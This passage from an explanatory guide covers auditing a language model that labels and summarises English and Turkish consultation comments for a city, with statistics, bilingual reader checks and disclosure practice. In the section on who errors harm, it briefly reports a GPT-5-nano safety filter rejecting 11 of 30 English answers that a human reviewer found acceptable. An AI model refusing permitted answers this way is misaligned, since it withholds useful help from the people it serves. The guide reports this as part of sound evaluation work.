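Next, staff trace each point in one summary to the comment that supports it best. Only one of the 20 points traces to a Turkish comment. Turkish comments make up 10% of the collection, so proportional coverage would be two points.

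This summary alone is weak evidence of a problem. If each point had an independent 10% chance of coming from a Turkish comment, the chance of one or none would be:

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.39

An unbiased model would produce a summary like this about 39% of the time. Even if the points were independent, the city would need about 12 summaries to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the Turkish share from 10% to 5%.

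However, the points in one summary aren't independent. A model that has just written about one Turkish comment may go on to a similar one, or may avoid the topic because it's already covered. In an extreme case where the points came in four blocks of five, with each block drawn from a single language, the chance of one or no Turkish points would rise to 66%.

The city should therefore treat each summary as one observation. Suppose the 20 summaries of the original collection average 1.2 Turkish points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The margin of error is about 0.4, so the long-run average is probably between 0.8 and 1.6, below the target of two. This estimate applies only to these 1,000 comments, since all 20 summaries draw on them.

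### Step 4: Have bilingual readers check a sample

Two readers fluent in both languages label the 48 comments whose labels changed, without seeing the model's labels. They label as severe 30 of the 36 comments that the model called severe only in English, and six of the 12 that it called severe only in Turkish. The English label was therefore right for 36 of the 48 comments and the Turkish label for 12.

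The readers also label a random 100 of the 352 comments whose labels stayed the same, and disagree with the model's label on four. That suggests about 14 of the 352 are mislabeled in both languages, which a swap test can't detect. In total, about 12.5% of the Turkish labels and 6.5% of the English ones are wrong.

Readers should also look for concerns that the summary leaves out. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a calculator for deciding how many responses people need to read. For 5,000 responses with 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses, it recommends a random sample of 120. That gives roughly 95% confidence that every theme appears at least once.

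The same method fails for a language with few comments. A random 120 of the city's comments would include only about 12 in Turkish, and those 12 would have a 54% chance of missing a concern shared by 5% of Turkish commenters (0.95¹² = 0.54). To be equally confident about 15 such concerns, the readers would need to read 67 of the 100 Turkish comments, so they might as well read them all. The department has people read every response when a consultation has fewer than 50.

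With a larger collection, it makes sense to sample a similar number of comments from each language and weight the results by language when calculating an overall figure. Even if readers find no mistakes in a sample of 30 comments, the true error rate could be almost 10%.

The model's confidence may not help auditors choose which comments to check. The Department for Transport found that its models' confidence appeared to be near its maximum for every label it tested, including wrong ones.

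Readers can also be wrong or disagree. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, had two policy advisers label responses for a test of Consult, another consultation tool. They agreed on only 62% of the themes and made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases. In a larger test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched one another.

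The city's two readers should therefore label some of the same comments independently and discuss any differences. Hiding the model's labels helps keep their judgment independent. The transport department's tool had an F1 score of 0.75 against labels people had assigned without seeing its output, and 0.93 when reviewers only corrected its labels. The gap may partly reflect the different responses used in the two tests, but some reviewers may also have accepted labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

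### How the audit compares with published practice

Researchers often skip such checks in the languages where they matter most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-technology research, up to November 2025. Its keyword search found 650 papers on LLM judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those used a language model to evaluate text.

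Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. In one study of a judge for dialogues in five languages, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no such check, and three of those used a judge on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of models.

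Turkish is better supported, but judgments on Turkish text still need checking. The only surveyed paper devoted entirely to Turkish (Umutlu et al.) found that LLM judges were generally less effective than human annotators, especially on cultural common sense.

The survey excludes papers in which a model only labels existing text, as the city's model does in step 1. Its checklist covers both uses, though, and most of its questions fit the audit:

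| Question on the checklist | The city's audit |
|---|---|
| Would a method without a language model work as well? | Missing; staff could count comments that name the evening route |
| Do several judges give similar results? | Missing; a second model could label the 400 comments |
| Is the judge accurate in each language? | Step 4 |
| How certain are the results for each language? | Partly; step 1 gives a margin only for the difference |
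| Do people disagree about the right answer? | Step 4, if both readers label some of the same comments |
| Who are the human readers, and what do they know? | Missing; the city should record this |
| Could there be cultural bias as well as language errors? | Partly; the readers need to know local Turkish speakers |

The checklist has no questions about swap tests, reruns or a summary's coverage. It is mainly meant to improve experiments that evaluate language models, while the city has to combine two languages in one result.

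Official evaluations can leave similar gaps. The Department for Transport tested whether its tool was less accurate for 129 people whose main language wasn't English and found no significant difference, but all 129 had answered in English. The department also used the tool on 377 survey responses from Kharkiv, after government translators had put them into English. Reviewers changed few of the tool's labels, but that doesn't show how well it handles Ukrainian.

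### Who the same error harms

If a model misses six additional serious cases per hundred comments when the comments are in Turkish, the consequences depend on what the model is used for.

Each mistake a safety filter makes affects a particular person. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* gives the example of a chatbot that tells a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. The advice looks harmless but could expose them to arrest or deportation. A filter that misses such advice in one language endangers the people who use that language, even if its average error rate is low.

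A filter that blocks too much also does harm. GPT-5-nano, filtering with an English policy, rejected 11 of 30 English answers from Mistral Small and 7 of the 30 Farsi ones. The human reviewer rejected none of the English answers and two of the Farsi ones. If the chatbot had withheld every answer the filter rejected, English speakers would have lost more useful answers than Farsi speakers.

In a public consultation, one mislabelled comment rarely matters, but a consistent error can leave a whole group's concern out of the decision. The people affected may never find out, since a resident who sees no mention of the evening route could assume that few others complained about it. A consultation usually leaves time to find and correct the error before anyone acts on the summary.

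Undercounting complaints matters less in a digest of product reviews. If 10% of the reviews are in Turkish and the model understates their complaint rate by six percentage points, the overall rate drops by only 0.6 points, and a shopper might buy a slightly worse kettle. But if the missed complaint is that the kettle gives electric shocks, the digest needs the same care as a safety filter. Undercounting would also give an unfair advantage to a seller whose reviews are mostly in Turkish.

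### Use, use with disclosure, or human reading

Staff should decide which results would be acceptable before they see any, because people are tempted to excuse a problem once the summary is finished. They can then choose among three options.

Using the summary without a special warning is reasonable when the stakes are low, people have checked the model in every language, and even the largest plausible difference between languages wouldn't change what anyone does. Most review digests could meet this standard with a difference of six points.

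Disclosure is enough when readers can take the difference the audit finds into account, or when staff have largely corrected it. For example, a summary could state that its Turkish complaint counts are probably too low. Disclosure doesn't make up for an omitted concern, because a warning that the summary may be incomplete doesn't tell the council what is missing.

People should read the comments themselves when a mistake could seriously harm someone, when nobody has checked the model in that language, or when how prominently the summary presents a concern depends on the language it was written in. Reviewing every answer by hand may be impractical for a safety filter, so the team would need strong evidence before relying on the model. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful answers in a language, the team would have to test it on about 300 harmful examples in that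 language without a single miss.

The city's summary fails because of the evening route, so the two readers should read all 100 Turkish comments. Users of the transport department's tool reported that reviewing 100 responses took an average of 160 minutes, with a range of 45 minutes to five hours. Reading 100 comments is therefore probably less work than the audit, which required translating 400. The audit makes more sense for a city that expects thousands of comments or plans to use the same model again.

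If people label the Turkish comments and the model labels the English ones, the city may introduce a new inconsistency, because the people could be stricter than the model. The same people should also label a random sample of the English comments so that the city can correct for the difference.

A new model or prompt requires a new audit. The Department for Transport had to revise its prompts and evaluate its tool again whenever it upgraded the models. The city can reuse its 400 translated comments, so later audits will cost much less.

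### What to publish with the result

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy shows how little one can learn from a general accuracy figure. *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), by the country's innovation department, ISED, reports that the consultation drew more than 64,600 responses in October 2025. The department classified them with Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. After human checks, it reported a success rate of at least 90%.

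The report appeared in English and French, but it doesn't give a success rate for each language. If a tenth of the responses had been in French, 95% accuracy in English and 45% in French would still have given 90% overall. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* also points out that the department didn't explain what counted as success.

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, objects more broadly in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the department didn't publish its prompts, classification criteria or review procedures, or identify which parts of the report a model had written. The department did publish the responses, so for BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, journalists could count how often each topic came up.

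In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 nano to find topics in 4,322 responses to a consultation on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. Their public dashboard links each topic to exact quotations, can break down the topics by language, and shows the model and its settings. The system also records which passages the model didn't read.

About 99% of the quotations matched the original text. Checking for a match makes invented evidence easy to find, but it doesn't show that the model understood the quotation. The model could quote *Otobüs bir zahmet vaktinde gelse* perfectly and still take it for a polite wish. Quotations also can't reveal topics that the model missed. A higher share of comments with no assigned topic in one language would be a useful warning sign.

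For its own report, the city should publish:

- the number of comments in each language, and whether the model read originals or translations
- the model, its version and settings, the date and the full prompt
- the flip rate, net shift and rerun results, with margins of error
- the readers' results for each language, their qualifications, and any language that nobody checked
- the number of comments behind each point, by language, with quotations in the original
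- which passages a model wrote, and what staff changed

DSIT publishes a similar record for Consult. The record describes the model, test results, risks and arrangements for human review, but includes no results for responses in other languages.

A summary that reports margins of error should explain what they cover, because intervals that reflect only random variation don't account for a model consistently missing Turkish complaints. The Department for Transport gives its users confidence intervals for how common each theme is. It also advises its staff to describe broad proportions rather than exact percentages, partly because the people who respond to a consultation aren't a representative sample of the public.

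Publishing the comments lets others check the work, but removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy. Attard-Frost warns that the Canadian data still includes job descriptions and personal stories that could identify someone. The risk is greater in a small language group, where mentioning a street and a night shift might be enough to identify a person. The city could publish all the labels and counts, but only short quotations that identify nobody.

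The note beside the summary can be brief: "A language model labelled 900 English and 100 Turkish comments. In a test on 400 comments, it labelled 30% severe in English but only 24% in Turkish. Two bilingual staff members therefore read every Turkish comment and corrected the summary." The city should publish the summary and this note in Turkish too, so the people who wrote the Turkish comments can point out anything still missing.
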